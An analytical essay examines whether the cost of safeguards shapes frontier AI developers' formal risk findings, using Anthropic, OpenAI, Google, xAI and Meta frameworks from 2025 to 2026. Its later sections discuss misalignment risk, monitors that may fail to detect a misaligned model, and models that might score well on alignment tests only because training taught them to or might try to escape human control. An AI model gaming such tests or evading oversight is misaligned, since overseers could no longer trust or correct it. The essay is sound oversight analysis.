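A developer with a safety framework has promised to add safeguards before releasing any model it finds may be dangerous. An executive who warns about extinction in an essay doesn't have to do anything about a particular model. If the cost of safeguards affects what developers conclude about risk, the effect should be visible in the formal findings they make under these frameworks.

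### How a finding leads to a safeguard

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and other leading companies followed with their own. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, staff begin with a preliminary assessment of a new model. If that leaves doubt, they test it thoroughly, and the company decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. The company then checks whether its safeguards meet the standard for that threshold.

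Anthropic called these standards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the baseline, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected the models' weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated attackers other than states. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that ASL-3 also applied when the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold.

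A developer therefore has a reason not to find that its model requires an expensive safeguard. It can avoid that finding without lying by testing less thoroughly, treating an ambiguous result as reassuring, or defining the threshold so that the model falls just below it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability q that its model is dangerous. It expects to lose L if it releases a dangerous model without protection, and a safeguard costing C would prevent the loss completely. Using the safeguard is worthwhile when:

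q > C/L

If L is 100 and C is 20, the developer will protect the model only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 20 per cent. If C falls to 1, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. A developer that put the chance at 5 per cent would release the model unprotected when C is 20 and treat it as dangerous when C is 1. Cheaper safeguards should therefore produce more risk findings, especially precautionary ones, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

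### Filters and findings in 2025

Biological misuse is the best test, because safeguards against it became much less burdensome while developers were deciding what to say about the risk. In October 2024 Anthropic was still building its ASL-3 safeguards. It planned limits on who could use a less restricted model, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and quick fixes for jailbreaks. The early prototype of its filter refused too many harmless requests to be usable, but by February 2025 the company had a version that rarely refused them.

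The table shows what five developers had done by the end of August 2025.

| Developer | Safeguards against biological misuse | Formal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Improved filter reported in February, used with Claude Opus 4 from May | 22 May: could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | Monitor reported for o3 and o4-mini in April, two-stage version for ChatGPT Agent in July | 17 July: treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability, as a precaution |
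| Google | Extra safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August | 1 August: model had reached an early-warning threshold |
| xAI | Filters reported for Grok 4 in August | None, as its framework set a limit on harmful answers instead |
| Meta | Could not enforce filters on copies that people downloaded | None when it released Llama 4 in April |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made their findings within about ten weeks of one another, and each had safeguards ready. All three made cautious claims. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protection. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google set its early-warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous, to give itself time to prepare. One would expect findings like these from developers once precautions had become affordable.

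Meta's position fits this pattern too. In its framework, published that February, Meta said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk. Because Meta gave its weights away, a "high" finding could have meant abandoning the release altogether, which would have been very expensive. But Llama 4 was also less capable than its rivals' best models, so Meta may have had no "high" risk to report.

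xAI avoided the problem by measuring something else. Its framework required the model to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of forbidden questions. A developer that sets its limit this way can meet it with a filter and never has to decide formally whether the unprotected model is dangerous.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing the protections when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them, because it expected that later models might. An expectation of danger therefore led to the spending that made the safeguard available, which complicates the idea that a cheap filter produced the finding. DuPont's research on substitutes had similarly affected how soon the world could do without CFCs.

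The extra computing the filter needed fell sharply only in 2026, too late to influence Anthropic's risk finding. In May 2025 Anthropic still described it as "moderate", although by then the filter blocked fewer harmless requests than it had before.

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still listed strong biological safeguards among the measures that had been "very costly to us commercially". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement, which was part of a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic from the advocacy group Encode. Amodei said Anthropic had the safeguards because trials had shown worrying results about how much its models could help, and because it had seen and blocked what may have been attempts to make weapons.

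If Amodei is right, the main cost of the safeguards is lost customers, which a measurement of computing leaves out, and Anthropic kept the safeguards anyway. But he was trying to show that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, so he had a reason to stress the cost. Utilities and carmakers had exaggerated costs to avoid a rule, and a company that wants people to trust its motives also has a reason to exaggerate costs.

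### Were the models simply more capable?

The models were improving throughout this period, and that alone could explain the findings. In February 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Five months later, it treated one of its models as having that ability.

Anthropic released two models on the same day in May 2025. According to the document it published with them, it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4, and about 1.7 times as high with Sonnet 4, as people without either model. The same filter was available for both models, so its availability does not explain why Anthropic used it on only one.

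The drawbacks of filtering could still have contributed. A filter adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller model, and wrongly blocked requests would have annoyed Sonnet's users too. In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more capable than Sonnet 4, under ASL-3. By then Anthropic had also halved the number of harmless requests its filters wrongly flagged, so capability and the drawbacks of filtering had again changed together.

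Cases in which a developer had a working filter but did not make the finding are more telling. Anthropic described its improved filter three weeks before releasing Sonnet 3.7, then judged that the model did not need ASL-3. OpenAI had a monitor for biological requests on o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 but concluded that neither model had reached its High level. If an affordable filter were enough to prompt a finding of danger, both companies might have made one earlier.

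ASL-3 also required better security, which Anthropic may not have had ready in February. With that caveat, growing capability seems to explain which models the developers chose to protect and roughly when. The cheaper filter better explains why they could act while still unsure of the risk. A precautionary ASL-3 release with the filter's early prototype would hardly have been a viable product.

Filters are more disruptive in cybersecurity than in biology, because someone repairing a flaw in a program may ask the same questions as someone who wants to exploit it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, seven months after it did so for biology. That delay is consistent with developers making formal risk findings sooner where safeguards are less disruptive, but it would also have occurred if models had become dangerous in biology first. Google reported an early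 warning for cyberattacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, before its early warning for biology. An early warning commits a company to less than a full finding, which may have made it easier to issue.

### Changing the requirement

A developer can make a finding and still avoid part of the cost by changing what the finding requires. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. The security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop some of its own employees from stealing a model.

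Anthropic called the revision minor. A critic objected that the exclusion covered anyone with access to systems that process model weights, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees that was. The change mattered little if it covered only a handful of engineers, but if it covered most of the research staff, the company had excluded a large part of the threat just before it would have had to defend against it.

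Guarding against insiders often burdens a company more than guarding against outsiders, because it restricts the people who build the models. Anthropic adopted more than 100 other security controls, including one that interferes little with ordinary work. It limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which makes theft slow because the weights are so large. If they fill 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at a megabyte per second, giving the company much longer to notice.

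So Anthropic met the parts of the standard that it could meet by the deadline and narrowed the part that it perhaps could not. This supports the idea that cost influences frameworks, although it affected the safeguard rather than the risk finding. The company also said it would keep working on defences against more sophisticated insiders, so it had not declared the threat unimportant.

Developers have also changed their policies so that a risk finding commits them to less. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version requires the company to publish goals for safety work and regular reports on the risks from all its models. Calvin complained that the rewrite abandoned earlier promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not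 show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

Dropping a promise to stop lowers C in the inequality q > C/L, just as a better filter does. A developer may then acknowledge a danger more readily even though nobody has found a cheaper way to prevent it. Someone counting findings would see more acknowledged dangers and might wrongly attribute the increase to cheaper safeguards.

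Not every change loosened the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could pause development even when its policy did not require a pause, which became relevant that November.

### Automated research, where the remedy is expensive

If the cost explanation is right, developers will be slowest to declare dangers that are expensive to reduce. AI that speeds up AI research is a likely example. It could produce systems faster than people can learn to control them, and the obvious remedy is to use it less, which would mean giving up one of its main benefits.

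In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Nine months earlier, similar doubt about biological weapons had been enough for the company to activate its ASL-3 safeguards.

That difference is some of the best evidence for the cost explanation, but it also has a more innocent explanation. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. The company had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required,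 even though it did not formally find that the model had crossed it.

Anthropic's February risk report argued that the risks from automated research were very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. By August, Anthropic's models had reached the top of its best tests, so the tests could no longer measure how much further the models had improved. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk low, but with noticeably less conviction.

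On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it based the finding on expected models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

No remedy for runaway AI research had become cheap by then, so this finding counts against the idea that developers acknowledge only the risks they can afford to fix. The timing suggests other causes, since METR had published two assessments five days earlier, based on extensive access to the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already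 crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help.

Liability may also have mattered, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. Because Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February, the finding probably committed it to less than it would have a year earlier. Any of these factors could explain the November finding better than the cost of safeguards, and outsiders cannot easily separate their effects. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

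In August, Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It had no cheap remedy for that risk either. But the "low" rating did not require it to do anything expensive, and the company noted that the evidence might still have supported "very low".

### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

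In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard shortly before applying it. Eighteen months later it decided that its security and alignment were not good enough for the next generation of models, and delayed training while it improved both. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay did much less to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model suggests that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026) thinks is slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most progress can continue without the new AI model.

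Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up during very rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

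These estimates measure time gained, but Anthropic said its main reasons for the delay were better security and alignment. Six weeks of work that made the model much harder to steal could justify the delay even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

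The small estimate makes it unclear how much Anthropic gave up. If its research barely slows down, it may lose less than six weeks of its lead, though it could still lose sales because customers buy finished models. Either way, the company made a sacrifice that its framework did not require, and OpenAI had done something similar. In September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. The incidents seem to have changed the companies' conduct while the remedy was still burdensome.

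An even more expensive finding would be that nobody can build advanced AI safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if it came to believe this, so the company would lose its business. He thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making them that small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. They may honestly disagree about a hard technical question, but if cost influences findings at all, a developer would be slowest to make this one.

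### Low risk, for which reason?

A cheap safeguard can also skew a finding the other way, by making a developer too confident that a model is safe. Whether a low risk rating will last depends on what keeps the risk low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on several claims. Some are about what the models can do, for example, that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret. Others are about whether the models are misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were. Anthropic judged safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe for the kinds of misalignment it already knew about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for a severe and unknown kind that affected everything a model did.

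In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that the company kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

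METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company was reviewing it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low risk estimate matters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 20 per cent chance that it would try if it could, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.1 per cent. If the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5 per cent. Someone who thought the safeguards explained the original low figure would not expect this increase.

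A developer can sincerely believe that an inexpensive monitor works because no catastrophe followed its installation. But if the model was never capable of causing a catastrophe, none would have occurred without the monitor either.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are an example of misplaced confidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months without the company noticing. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, it also revised its February conclusion about chemical and biological risk.

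Tests of a filter measure how well it works when it is on. If a filter blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous requests it checks, but a tenth of all dangerous requests bypass it, 14.5 per cent succeed instead of 5 per cent. The increase in risk at Anthropic was probably smaller, since contractors hired by a company are less likely than anonymous strangers to be looking for a weapon. Still, the February finding had relied on protection that was partly missing. Anthropic corrected the finding because it learned something new about the safeguard, and the error had nothing to do with the safeguard's price.

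Outsiders would find such mistakes more easily if developers made testable claims. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that others can clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A company's model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to do well on those tests. Until better claims and measures exist, a developer can report low risk after adding a cheap safeguard, and neither its managers nor its critics will know how much the safeguard contributed.
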